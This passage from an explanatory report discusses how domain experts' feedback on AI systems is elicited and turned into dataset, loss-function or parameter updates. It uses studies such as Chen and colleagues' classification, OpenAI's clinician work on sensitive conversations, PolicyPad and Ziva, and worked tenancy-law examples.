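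Many of the papers were also vague about who these experts were. Of the 112, 51 gave no explicit definition of expertise, and for 29 of those Díaz and Smith could not work out an obvious one from the rest of the paper. One paper from 2003 called its system's testers experts in biology, though they were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that did give a basis for expertise most often cited a qualification or a job, and less often years of experience.

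Díaz and Smith searched only titles, so they would have missed projects that involved experts deeply but didn't mention it there. Their examples run from 1997 to 2021, and chatbot teams may behave differently. InstructAI's team did in some respects. A scholar of teaching set its goals, consultants had given interviews and helped sketch features before the researcher arrived, and experts later revised the criteria. The same people advised the team in one month and supplied training data in another. Deskilling therefore seems to describe particular tasks better than whole projects.

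The missing definitions matter because a developer who doesn't know a field may pick the wrong expert. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study in which social work graduate students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The students missed details of gang interactions that the community members recognised, even though the community members had coached them. A developer who looked only at qualifications would have hired the students. The study doesn't show whether the community members' labels would have produced a better model.

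### Whose knowledge was missing?

Experts' lack of understanding of AI may not explain all these difficulties. One way to check is to imagine replacing InstructAI's consultants with engineers and ask which problems would remain.

Engineers would probably have grasped the idea of an AI judge sooner. *KnowledgeShovel* (2022) describes a similar gap among scientists helping to build a database of findings from research papers. They misunderstood which tasks AI could do, so they expected a different process from the one the developers could offer. A better briefing may close some of this gap. InstructAI's experts began to understand the judge once they saw sample scores alongside its explanations.

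But engineers would have been just as bored by a simulator that repeated itself, and they would have had the same 90 minutes and no live preview. Lecturers would still have been unhappy about having their private conversations recorded. Technical training for the consultants would not have solved these problems, because they came from the design of the work and the setting.

Other problems came from what the developers didn't know. They could tell that their first criteria were generic, but couldn't improve them without help. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), specialists in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for judging a chatbot before seeing any of its answers. They drew on the science of diet, how to change people's habits and research on teaching mathematics, none of which was in the question the chatbot was given. The study compared the specialists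 with lay users and language models, not with engineers. But most engineers are lay users in nutrition, so their criteria would presumably have similar gaps.

The same ignorance can stop developers from finding the right person to ask. From 2019 to 2023, Narayanan and colleagues followed AI developers at a large fashion company they call Weave. They compared two projects in which the same developers followed the same steps. The developers looked for the relevant experts, interviewed them, watched them work and then tried to define a problem that AI could solve. The developers had no authority to make the experts meet them.

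The first project was a tool to decide how to distribute about 5,000 products a week among some 180 shops. The head of the supply chain explained how the work was organised, and the developers soon found the allocators, whose job was to make these decisions. Allocators did little else, were clearly responsible for the task, and all did it in much the same way. Each conversation added to what the developers had already learned, and the company adopted the finished tool widely.

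The second project was meant to help shops schedule their staff. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's job, which was mainly about sales. Managers did it differently, and it was unclear who in the company was responsible for it. The developers went back and forth between groups that contradicted each other, and were still unsure how scheduling worked after many rounds of interviews. Senior management eventually told them to stop.

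Neither the allocators nor the managers were AI specialists, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. Inexperience among the developers does not explain it either, since they had already made the approach work once. Two projects are a small sample, and staffing a shop may be harder to model than distributing stock. Even so, it would help developers to find out early whether anyone in particular is responsible for the task, and whether two people who do it would describe it the same way.

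Developers and experts can also both fill gaps in their knowledge during a project. Van den Broek and colleagues (2021) studied developers who were building a system to help a large organisation choose job candidates. According to the abstract, reprinted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, the developers had intended to exclude the human experts from the process. Working with the technology led both groups to reconsider how they arrived at their knowledge, and they ended up combining machine learning with the experts' judgement.

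### Are engineers easier to work with?

Chen and colleagues did not test their claim that technical experts' feedback is easier to act on. No other published study seems to have compared the two groups directly, but relevant research is scattered across computing, medicine and management, so one may exist. For now, the claim rests on indirect evidence.

The closest study to a direct comparison is *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes* (Crisan, Shang and Brochu, 2023), an experiment at the software company Tableau. The researchers recruited 20 people who regularly analysed data, half of them with formal training in machine learning or data science. Each participant saw charts of 50 films that a model had supposedly sorted by genre, with deliberate mistakes such as *Dr. Strangelove* among the romances. Participants could move, recolour or resize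 a film's mark to show the model what to change. A researcher played the model and moved the other marks in response.

The two groups mostly tried to correct the same things in similar ways, and participants' personal preferences predicted what they would do better than their training did. The trained group more often added new kinds of information, such as weights to show which films mattered most. They also asked for measures of the model's performance, while the other group wanted explanations of its behaviour.

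Nearly everyone in both groups, including people with formal training, wanted to put some films in more than one genre. *Die Hard*, for example, is an action film set on Christmas Eve. The model was supposed to give each film a single genre, so a developer would have had to redefine the task to use this feedback.

The study is a limited test of the claim. The participants without formal training still worked with models regularly, so they were much more like engineers than like tenancy lawyers. There was also no real model to retrain, so Crisan and colleagues could not measure whose corrections would have improved a model.

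Technical people also misunderstand one another. In *When Domains Collide*, Feng, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 software engineers and 12 domain experts at Microsoft who wrote software together. The domain experts included a physicist and several biostatisticians, but also data scientists and machine-learning researchers, whom Chen and colleagues would count as technical experts. One of the biostatisticians spoke of "philosophical differences" over how to develop software. From the interviews, the team identified 21 sources of friction in what each side expected of the other. They then asked 293 people, mostly from open-source projects, how often they had encountered these frictions.

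Feng and colleagues also describe earlier research on data scientists who worked with software engineers. Coworkers often misunderstood the data scientists' work, and the data scientists had to keep justifying its value. When one team built the model and another built the product around it, neither understood how to put the two together. These findings cast doubt on the idea that there are few barriers between technical people, but they don't show that engineers are as hard to work with as doctors, because sharing a codebase is a different job from commenting on a chatbot's answers.

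Knowing how AI works can make someone a less critical judge of it. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without a background in AI three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons in plain language, one only described its actions, and one displayed the numbers it used to choose them. Both groups placed unwarranted trust in the numbers, and those with a background in AI were more prone to it. If the same happens when engineers review a medical model, a precise-looking score might reassure them more than it should.

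On this evidence, engineers probably do need less explanation of the system, and they are more likely to name something a developer can change. They are also usually close by. InstructAI's developers rated the chatbot's answers themselves largely because they were available and the consultants were tired of doing it. They could also act on their own ratings without interpreting anyone else's. But Szymanski and colleagues give no figure for how often those ratings matched what the consultants would have said, so it is impossible to tell how much was lost by relying on the developers.

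## How does an expert's remark become a change in a model?

InstructAI's developers could act on their own ratings because they already knew what they wanted to change. When a remark comes from a doctor or lawyer, the developer first has to work out which part of the model or its training to change. Chen and colleagues created a classification in 2022 to help with this step. It sorts feedback into two levels, depending on whether the expert describes particular cases or the model's behaviour in general, and sorts the developer's possible responses into three types of model update.

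### What a practitioner can change

The classification covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. Take a model that predicts whether a convicted person will commit another crime. Each training example holds some facts about one person, *x*, and what that person went on to do, *y*. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss function *L*(*x*, *y*; θ) is a number for how badly a model with those parameters predicts that example. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

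minimise Σ *L*(*x*, *y*; θ) over all θ in Θ, where the sum covers every example (*x*, *y*) in *D*

Here *D* is the dataset, and Θ is the parameter space, meaning all the parameter settings the practitioner allows. The practitioner chooses *D*, *L* and Θ, and can later change any of them.

A dataset update replaces the dataset *D* with *D*′, for example by adding, relabelling or reweighting examples. A loss function update replaces *L* with *L*′, usually by adding a penalty: *L*′ = *L* + λ*R*. *R* measures how far the model departs from what the expert asked for, and λ (lambda) sets how much this counts compared with accurate prediction. A parameter space update replaces Θ with Θ′, which rules out some models or allows new ones.

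One request can lead to any of these updates. The city official mentioned earlier wanted a project's chance of funding to rise with the population. The practitioner can add examples in which it does, penalise the model when it doesn't, or consider only models in which the prediction cannot fall as the population rises. In a simple model that multiplies the population by a weight, this last option, restricting the parameter space, means forbidding negative weights, so the official's rule always holds. With a penalty, the model can still break the rule if past decisions in the dataset contradict it strongly enough. Extra examples are an even weaker guarantee, since the model may follow them only for the kinds of project they describe.

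### Six combinations

Observation-level feedback is a judgement about a particular case, such as a box a radiologist draws round the fracture on one X-ray. Domain-level feedback is a general statement about how the model should behave, such as one about which region matters on every X-ray. Chen and colleagues found existing methods for all six combinations of the two feedback levels and three types of update.

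| | Dataset update | Loss function update | Parameter space update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level feedback | An expert says that rotating an image should not change the prediction. The practitioner adds rotated copies of the training images. | An expert asks for favourable predictions to be as common in one group as in another. The practitioner adds a penalty for unfairness. | A doctor thinks the model's estimate of risk rises wrongly with age, and redraws that part of the curve. |
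| Observation-level feedback | A radiologist labels new scans. The practitioner adds them to the dataset. | An expert marks the cases where a mistake would do most harm. The practitioner makes errors on them count for more. | An expert looks at cases the model confuses and names a fact that separates them. The practitioner adds it as a new input, with its own weight. |

The penalty for unfairness shows how an expert's request can change when it is turned into a formula. One version that Chen and colleagues cite is *R* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's average probability of a favourable prediction for people in the protected group. The expert wanted both groups to receive favourable predictions at equal rates. But this penalty keeps falling until *p* reaches 1, whatever the other group's rate, so the practitioner has to find a value of λ, the penalty's weight, at which the rates are roughly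 equal.

With some models, experts can edit the result directly instead of using the penalty. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for editing generalized additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each fact about a patient and add the contributions up. A doctor can therefore see the contribution of age as a curve on a screen. In the paper's example, doctors smooth the curve between ages 81 and 87 so that the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia rises gradually, as they would expect. During the edit, the tool shows the effect on the model's performance and the characteristics of the affected patients. It also keeps a history in which doctors can record their reasons or undo a change.

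Experts could correct a rule in MYCIN in much the same way. But this kind of editing only works when the model is simple enough to draw, and a language model has no curve for age that an expert could edit.

### A lawyer comments on a model of reoffending

To illustrate the classification, Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and might make any of three remarks.

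In the easiest case, the lawyer says that the dataset contains too few people from a minority group. Collecting more records may be expensive or impossible, so the practitioner may reweight the existing ones instead. If the dataset holds 900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority, counting each minority record nine times gives the two groups equal weight in the total loss. Reweighting adds no new information, however. If those 100 people all passed through one city's courts, the model will depend even more on how that city's courts behave.

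The paper classifies this remark as observation-level feedback, but elsewhere it gives a request to balance a dataset between groups as an example of domain-level feedback. The two remarks are nearly the same, so the boundary between the levels is less firm than it appears in the table. Practitioners may find the classification more useful as a list of possible updates than as a way to sort remarks.

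In the next case, the lawyer says of one of the model's inputs, "This factor usually has limited importance for predicting recidivism." This is domain-level feedback because it is a general statement. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible updates. The practitioner can generate extra data in which the factor has no correlation with reoffending, or add a penalty to the loss function when the factor strongly influences the prediction. The first update goes further than the lawyer did, because it teaches the model that the factor has no importance rather than limited importance. Both updates also leave out "usually", although the lawyer may have had particular exceptions in mind.

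The hardest remark to act on is "I have a general sense of what the model should not do." It contains no instruction, and the practitioner can't tell which level of feedback the lawyer means to give. Chen and colleagues recommend continuing the conversation in one of two ways. If the model is simple and the lawyer is short of time, the lawyer could try editing the model directly. A lawyer who is willing to answer a series of questions could instead compare pairs of people and say whether the model should treat the two people in each pair alike.

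*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for using judgements that compare two people, and tests it on real reoffending data. Each judgement becomes a limit on how much higher the model may score one person than the other. Training then repeats two steps, raising the penalties on pairs that break their limits and finding the model that does best under the current penalties. After many rounds, averaging the models from all the rounds gives one that predicts nearly as well as the limits allow and breaks them only slightly.

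This makes the lawyer's vague sense usable, but only because the lawyer supplies much more than the original remark. Like TEIRESIAS, the method replaces a general question with specific cases. Wording such questions, and deciding whether to leave them open or offer fixed choices, is a separate problem.

### How much is "limited"?

A small calculation shows how much the lawyer's remark about the factor leaves undecided. Suppose the model gives the factor a weight *w*, and the data favour a weight of 0.8. Training without the lawyer's feedback can then amount to minimising (*w* − 0.8)², which is smallest at *w* = 0.8. To limit the factor's importance, the practitioner adds a penalty that grows with the weight, and minimises

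(*w* − 0.8)² + λ*w*²

At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(*w* − 0.8) + 2λ*w* = 0, which gives *w* = 0.8/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the weight falls to 0.4. If λ is 3, it falls to 0.2. Both weights fit the description "limited importance", but the factor has twice as much influence in the first model as in the second because of λ, which was chosen by the practitioner and not the lawyer.

The practitioner also chose the form of the penalty. A *w*² penalty shrinks the weight but never makes it zero. If the practitioner penalises λ*w* instead and keeps the weight from going negative, the result is *w* = 0.8 − λ/2. Setting λ to 1 now gives 0.3, and any λ of 1.6 or more removes the factor. In a real model with many inputs, the other weights adjust too. If the lawyer discounts a person's number of arrests, the model may give more weight to age at first arrest, which carries some of the same information.

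Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of settings such as λ out of expert feedback, because it is hard to get from someone who doesn't build models. That seems right, but a lawyer with no opinion about λ may well have one about how it affects the model's predictions. Suppose two people are identical except that one scores a point higher on the factor. The model's predictions for them will differ by 0.8 without a penalty, by 0.4 with λ = 1 and by 0.2 with λ = 3. If the lawyer says that a gap of more than 0.2 would be unreasonable, the practitioner can set λ to 3.

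When experts answer pairwise questions, someone still has to decide how strictly the model must follow their answers. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the algorithm finds the penalty for each pair automatically, but a person has to choose how large a gap to tolerate between two people who should get equal treatment, and how much total violation to allow across all pairs.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks respondents which people in a set of reoffending data are similar, and also how far apart their scores may be. An algorithm then makes the smallest changes to the model's scores that satisfy those answers. If two similar people have scores of 0 and 0.4, and the largest acceptable gap is 0.1, their scores become 0.15 and 0.25. The practitioner doesn't have to interpret the word "limited", because the respondents have given a number.

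Meeting a new limit can require larger changes to scores when an old limit still applies. In one of Shah's examples, put here on a 12-point scale, four people have scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12, and an existing rule says that neighbouring scores may differ by at most 4. A new rule says that the two lowest scores must be within 2 points of each other, and so must the two highest. Moving each score by one point gives 1, 3, 9 and 11, which satisfies the new rule but leaves a gap of 6 in the middle. To satisfy both rules, the scores have to become 2, 4, 8 and 10, so the largest change doubles from one point to two. MYCIN's builders reran their old cases after adding each new rule because rules can interact in this way.

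Someone also has to decide which pairs to ask about. Shah points out that if respondents only compare people within the same community, a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking any limits. A lawyer would spot that at once, but only if the practitioner shows them scores from both communities.

### Remarks that shouldn't lead to an update

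Some important feedback doesn't fit any of the six combinations. The lawyer might say, for example, that no court should use a model to predict reoffending. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners must take such views seriously, but leave them out of the classification. A practitioner who has to turn every comment into a change to the dataset, loss function or parameter space could easily misrecord the lawyer's objection as a request for a fairer model.

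Other remarks are correct but redundant. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues add that late in training, an expert may state a rule that the model has already learned from a large number of labels. They also say that feedback helps only when the expert cares about something beyond performance, such as fairness or how easy the model is to understand. This is too strong as a general claim. They recognise in the same paper that experts' labels are valuable when data are scarce, and more labels can then improve accuracy.

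### The same remark in a language model

The formula for supervised learning describes only part of how developers train a chatbot, so the classification needs extending. For example, the tenancy lawyer complained that advice to stop paying rent left out the landlord's likely response. A practitioner could use that complaint in at least four ways.

The most direct way is to add a rubric criterion, like the four-point penalty for reckless advice about rent in the earlier example. When developers train on the rubric's score, adding a criterion resembles a loss function update, and the criterion's weight works like λ. The answer that scored 0.3 would score 0.6 if the penalty were one point instead of four. A lawyer can at least understand and choose this number.

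The practitioner could also write an instruction, such as "whenever you discuss withholding rent, explain what the landlord may do", and add it to the text that the chatbot receives at the start of every conversation. This changes the model's input, which none of the three updates covers, and leaves the dataset, the loss function and the parameters unchanged. The instruction is quick to try and easy to remove, but the chatbot may not follow it every time.

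If the lawyer writes a better answer, the practitioner can add it to the training examples. The model then learns from everything in the answer, including its length, its tone and perhaps the law of one state, even though the lawyer only meant to add a warning.

Finally, the practitioner can show the lawyer two answers, one with the warning and one without, and add the lawyer's choice to the reward model's training data. If the answer with the warning is also longer, the reward model may learn to reward length instead of the warning.

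*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, sometimes by scoring it against an expert-written rubric and sometimes by choosing between two versions. The researchers had told the AI to write each piece at one of three levels of quality, so they knew which version was supposed to be better. The lawyers' direct choices agreed with the intended order 67% of the time and their rubric scores 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A choice took about two minutes and a rubric score nearly five.

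However, the better versions were usually longer. When the team rewrote the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones and asked again, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better work beyond what guessing would produce. This isn't necessarily a mistake by the lawyers, since good legal work may need more words, but a reward model trained on their choices would have trouble distinguishing thoroughness from padding. The study did not train a model on either kind of judgement. A practitioner who wants to know why an answer is worse still needs the rubric or a comment.

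### From a comment in the margin to a criterion

Experts often write comments before anyone has thought of a rubric. InstructAI's team turned experts' feedback into criteria by hand, in workshops. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to automate this step, using comments that reviewers had attached to particular passages.

The method requires each criterion to contain at least four things: when it applies, what concern to raise and in how much detail, where it stops and a neighbouring criterion begins, and some examples. For the lawyer's comment about rent, the criterion would apply when an answer suggests withholding rent, and the concern to raise would be the landlord's likely response. It might exclude answers that only explain how to challenge a rent increase. The example would be the lawyer's original comment, with the passage it refers to. The lawyer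 wrote only one sentence, so somebody else has to supply most of the criterion.

A language model drafts a rubric from a set of the expert's comments. The system then tests the rubric by using it to predict what the expert wrote about other passages. Another model compares each prediction with the real comment, and the system uses the mismatches to add, split, reword or remove criteria. This gives the practitioner a check that a workshop doesn't, because a rubric that misses the expert's concerns will lead to wrong predictions.

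On a scale from 0 to 10, the predictions for nine tasks scored an average of 2.9 without a rubric, 4.7 with the first version and 4.9 after refinement. The gains were much smaller on the two tasks that used people's real comments. Scores rose from 3.0 to 3.4 for reviews of research proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. For the other seven tasks, the researchers had generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a clear set of criteria to find. On one of these, about cybersecurity, scores rose from 1.2 to 7.4. Real experts may not have such clear criteria in mind, or may comment on whatever they happen to notice that day.

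With a good rubric, a small number of examples may be enough to improve a model substantially. *ComplexConstraints* is a set of tasks with rubrics written by experts. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 1,000 of its examples raised a model's score by 8.4 percentage points on a test that other people had written. Each task had between 10 and 40 criteria, so the training signal could reflect which parts of an answer had succeeded. The paper reports that experts' rubrics appeared more efficient than machine-written ones, but it calls the comparison suggestive because the models and training methods also differed.

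*Rubrics as Rewards* provides more evidence for using checklists than for using experts. Language models wrote its rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision. Those rubrics matched people's preferences better than rubrics written without a reference answer, so the human knowledge seems to have helped. But Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether the substitution works in fields such as law, where professionals may disagree about the reference answer.

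### What OpenAI's clinicians contributed

OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, published in October 2025, used nearly all of these forms. More than 170 clinicians took part, drawn from a network of almost 300 doctors and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. According to OpenAI, each did one or more of four things: wrote ideal replies to mental health questions, analysed the model's replies clinically, rated the safety of replies from different models, or gave general guidance. The guidance was domain-level feedback, and the rest mostly concerned particular replies.

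OpenAI staff used written guides, which the company calls taxonomies, to apply this knowledge in training. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from an attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI says the guides help it teach the model and measure its behaviour before and after release.

One of the published examples applies the principle that the model should respond with empathy but avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality. A user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the user's fear, states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers a short calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and gives a crisis number. A clinician could object to any one of these steps, which would be much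 harder with only the principle to review.

OpenAI does not say how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote or how it combined them with the guides in training, so nobody outside the company can trace a psychiatrist's remark to a particular change in the model, or tell whether the ideal replies helped more than the general advice.

### Two sets of results

OpenAI compared the GPT-5 update it released on 3 October 2025 with two earlier models. Clinicians compared its replies with those of GPT-4o. Automated tests compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5, and OpenAI also used that version as the baseline for estimating the change in real conversations.

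| Topic | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies that met the guidelines in automated tests, August to October | Estimated fall in replies that broke the guidelines in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

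For psychosis and mania, the automated tests showed the share of failing replies falling from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while the clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. These reductions are not directly comparable, because a percentage reduction depends on the starting point, and the automated tests started from the August model while the clinicians started from GPT-4o. Suppose the October model gives 12 bad replies to 100 questions. If GPT-4o gave 20, the reduction is 40%. If the August model gave 60, the reduction is 80%. Both figures would be correct even if the clinicians and the automated grader agreed about every reply.

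The evaluations differed in their graders as well as their starting models. The clinicians judged whether a reply was undesirable, and they didn't always agree. The automated grader was a language model that checked replies against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had also used its guides to train the October model, so a high score may partly mean that the model learned to follow them, including any mistakes they contain.

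The choice of test questions also affects how much a model appears to improve. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail a fifth of all questions, and their failures are unrelated. On just the questions the older model failed, it scores zero and the newer one scores about 80%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even so, a rise from 27% to 92% on such questions doesn't measure how much the model improved in general.

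The two comparisons have different strengths. Clinicians are better able than a language model to notice when a reply follows the guide but would still upset a patient. The August version of GPT-5 is a better baseline than GPT-4o for judging the update, because it differs from the October model in fewer other ways. To compare the clinicians with the automated grader directly, OpenAI would need to have them judge the same models' replies to the same questions. To measure what the clinicians' feedback contributed, it would also need a version of the October model trained without that feedback.

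The addendum also lists results on unrelated subjects. On a test of short factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and nothing shows that the mental health training caused them, but they are a reason to test the whole model after acting on an expert's remark.

The clinicians' work also affected later models through the tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it reported that mental health had become part of its standard pre-release safety checks. A psychiatrist's description of a bad reply to someone with delusions can therefore influence which later models the company considers safe, even if the training examples based on that description are no longer used.

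## What should experts be shown, and how should the questions be put?

Practitioners influence experts' feedback by choosing what to show them and how to word the question. A psychiatrist who reads one bad reply from a chatbot will probably comment on that reply, but one who is also shown the policy behind it may comment on a rule instead. Chen and colleagues described both choices as open problems in 2022 and called for studies of which displays and questions work best together. Researchers have tested parts of this, though often on people standing in for experts.

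### What the expert sees

The simplest thing to show experts is the model's output. From January to April 2024, nine mental health clinicians wrote rules for a chatbot in 19 online workshops organised by OpenAI and outside researchers. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), which draws on observations of the workshops, found that discussion became richer once the clinicians had example conversations to read. After reading some, one clinician said the chatbot should ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and who could offer support. Another suggested asking people to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10. The clinicians also noticed when a fault kept recurring, which showed them that it needed a rule.

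Davis had built TEIRESIAS on the same idea, that experts find a specific case easier to discuss than a general question. But the choice of cases also limits what experts talk about. If every conversation sent to the tenancy lawyer concerns unpaid rent, the practitioner will learn little about how the chatbot handles harassment or mould. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called Ziva that selects cases automatically. It groups texts by the words they use and shows the expert the most typical text from each group. This covers the common cases quickly but tends to leave out the unusual ones, where an expert's judgement may be most useful.

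Practitioners can also show experts a model's explanation of its output, or scores for how well it is doing. There is much less evidence about these, and some of it is discouraging. Ehsan and colleagues, for example, found that people placed unwarranted trust in a robot's numbers. *AnnotateThis* (2025) describes a system that displays eight kinds of information at once, including the model's label for each text, its explanation, and whether it gives the same label when run again. Research assistants used the system to write and revise instructions for a language model that searched social media posts for pessimism about tackling climate change.

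In the first of two studies, the model's accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points as the assistants revised their instructions. In the second, the assistants also had guidance meant to bring their judgement closer to domain experts', and accuracy rose by 18.5 points. The assistants' own labels moved about 2 points further from the experts' without the guidance and 3.6 points closer with it. Seeing more about the model seems to have helped them write better instructions but not judge posts more as an expert would. Because the assistants saw all eight kinds of information together, the results don't show whether the explanations helped more than the scores, or whether either helped at all.

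### Giving experts a version to try

The clinicians in the OpenAI workshops had no model that followed the rules they wrote, so they could not tell whether a rule worked or, as one said, whether it had "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They could have tried some ideas on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. They also spent a lot of time on the exact wording of labels, which a language model could have tidied up later.

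Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad with the clinicians' help. It combines a shared document with a chatbot that receives the document's text as instructions. An expert can change a rule, regenerate the chatbot's reply and see the difference. Saving the document updates the replies to all the example conversations. The experts can also rewrite a reply together, and a second language model then suggests a rule that would have produced a similar reply.

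The researchers tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes in a simpler version. The simpler version had the same document and chatbot, but lacked built-in example conversations, suggested rules and an automatic check of the rules against guidelines for writing good ones.

With PolicyPad, 52% of the experts' statements (40) were new compared with published policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, against 18% (10) with the simpler version. But other experts in the same field rated both sets of policies about equally important and agreed with them about equally. Some of the new ideas may also have come from the language model, because the experts accepted every rule it suggested. Novelty was hard to judge, and the two researchers who made the final decisions agreed only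 moderately before discussion (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The comparison also can't show how much it helps to see the effect of an edit immediately, because both versions allowed it. The experts used the feature constantly. When they noticed the chatbot overstepping its role, for instance by judging whether a risk was worth taking, they wrote a rule against it and checked the new reply. But that reply showed only how the chatbot followed the rule as an instruction. A chatbot trained on the same rule might apply it differently, and the experts would have to wait for the training to find out.

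### Four ways to ask about an eviction notice

Chen and colleagues distinguish open-ended questions, which the expert can answer in any way, from forced-choice questions, which offer options to choose from or rank. Either kind can be about a particular case or a general property of the model, which gives four forms.

Suppose a tenant tells the chatbot that the landlord has taped a notice to the door demanding the unpaid rent within three days. The chatbot replies that the notice isn't a court order, so the tenant can ignore it. The first part is true, but the advice is dangerous. In many places, paying within the three days would end the matter. If the tenant doesn't pay, the landlord can go to court, and a tenant who doesn't answer the court papers in time may lose automatically.

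| Form | Question for the lawyer | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, about a case | What, if anything, is wrong with this reply? | "It wastes the three days in which the tenant could still pay and stay." |
| Forced-choice, about a case | Which is safer for this tenant, this reply or one that adds "but watch for court papers"? | The second |
| Forced-choice, about a property | If a tenant hasn't said where they live, should the chatbot ask first, answer in general terms or refer them to a lawyer? | Ask first |
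| Open-ended, about a property | How should the chatbot deal with eviction notices? | "Never let a tenant miss a deadline." |

The open question about the reply is the best way to find faults the practitioner didn't know about. Here the lawyer mentions the three days, which a practitioner with no legal training would be unlikely to ask about. But the lawyer must decide what to mention, and may stop after the first fault or comment mainly on the tone. Reading the exchange and writing a useful comment could take several minutes.

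Choosing between two replies is quicker, but the second reply doesn't mention the three days either, so the lawyer has to pick a reply that could still lead to the tenant losing their home. A third option, "neither is safe", would let the lawyer report that there is a problem, and a space for comments would let them explain it.

When the forced choice is about a property of the chatbot's answers, one tick can affect thousands of conversations. But the practitioner has to know the plausible options beforehand, and the lawyer has to imagine many different tenants at once. Perhaps the chatbot should normally ask where the tenant lives, but give some immediate help first if the landlord is outside changing the locks. None of the three options allows for that, and a lawyer in a hurry will tick the closest one.

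The open question about eviction notices is the hardest to answer well. "Never let a tenant miss a deadline" is sensible, but the chatbot can't work out the deadline without asking for the date and place, and the lawyer may not have thought to say so. In the PolicyPad study, one group of lawyers wrote a more usable rule, that the chatbot should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Even this rule needs testing on cases, because a tenant who asks "Can I ignore this notice?" needs to know whether ignoring it would be wise.

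An AI practitioner new to housing law could start by asking a lawyer open questions about a few of the model's replies, use the answers to write the options for forced choices, and then check any general rule against more conversations. This order is based on what each form of question leaves out. No experiment has yet compared all four forms with the same experts.

### Asking for the reason behind a label

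Forced choices are quick but leave out the expert's reasons. Park and colleagues designed Ziva to collect reasons without taking much longer. They had interviewed four data scientists who built models for fields such as law and disaster recovery, and all four said they often needed help from experts who had little time. One of the four could get about an hour of expert time a week.

In Ziva, an expert first sorts example texts into topics. The expert then sees texts that are already labelled, such as restaurant reviews marked positive or negative, and justifies the label in one of five ways. In the first part of the test, 12 people tried these methods. Seven data scientists later ranked the methods by how useful the results would be to them, and the researchers turned the ranks into points, with a maximum of 35.

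| What the person does | Average time | Data scientists' points |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the words that justify the label | 39 seconds | 12.5 |
| Shortens the text to the part that justifies it | 107 seconds | 17.5 |
| Edits the text until the label no longer fits | 107 seconds | 22.5 |
| Highlights words that belong to a topic, such as tasty food | 37 seconds | 22.5 |
| Marks the thing ("cake") and its description ("moist") separately | 82 seconds | 30 |

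Each average comes from only three to five people, so the small differences mean little. Plain highlighting was among the quickest methods but the least useful to the data scientists. When 88 online workers tried the methods, those who highlighted words felt more successful than those who shortened texts, but also more stressed than those who used three of the other methods. The paper also calls highlighting more mentally demanding, but the measured differences could easily be due to chance.

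Park and colleagues also built simple programs from ten annotated reviews to test whether the reasons would help a model. The program based on plain highlighting found 89% of the positive reviews but only 3% of the negative ones. The program based on the method the data scientists ranked highest found 25% of the positive reviews and 11% of the negative ones, which is more even, but both programs were too inaccurate to use. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what the data scientists found informative than of what improves a model. The "experts" in the study were office workers, students and online workers with opinions about restaurants, and a lawyer might find it much harder to say which words in a reply make it dangerous.

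Still, editing a text until its label no longer fits looks promising for chatbots. The method came from one of the data scientists, who worked on legal texts and had struggled to connect the lawyers' explanations to the model. The data scientist had the lawyers make the smallest change to a text that would alter the model's label, rather than explain further. The tenancy lawyer could do something similar by changing "so you can ignore it" to "so you don't have to move out yet, but try to pay within the three days". This takes less work than writing an ideal reply and shows exactly which words made the original unsafe.

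### Criteria that shift during grading

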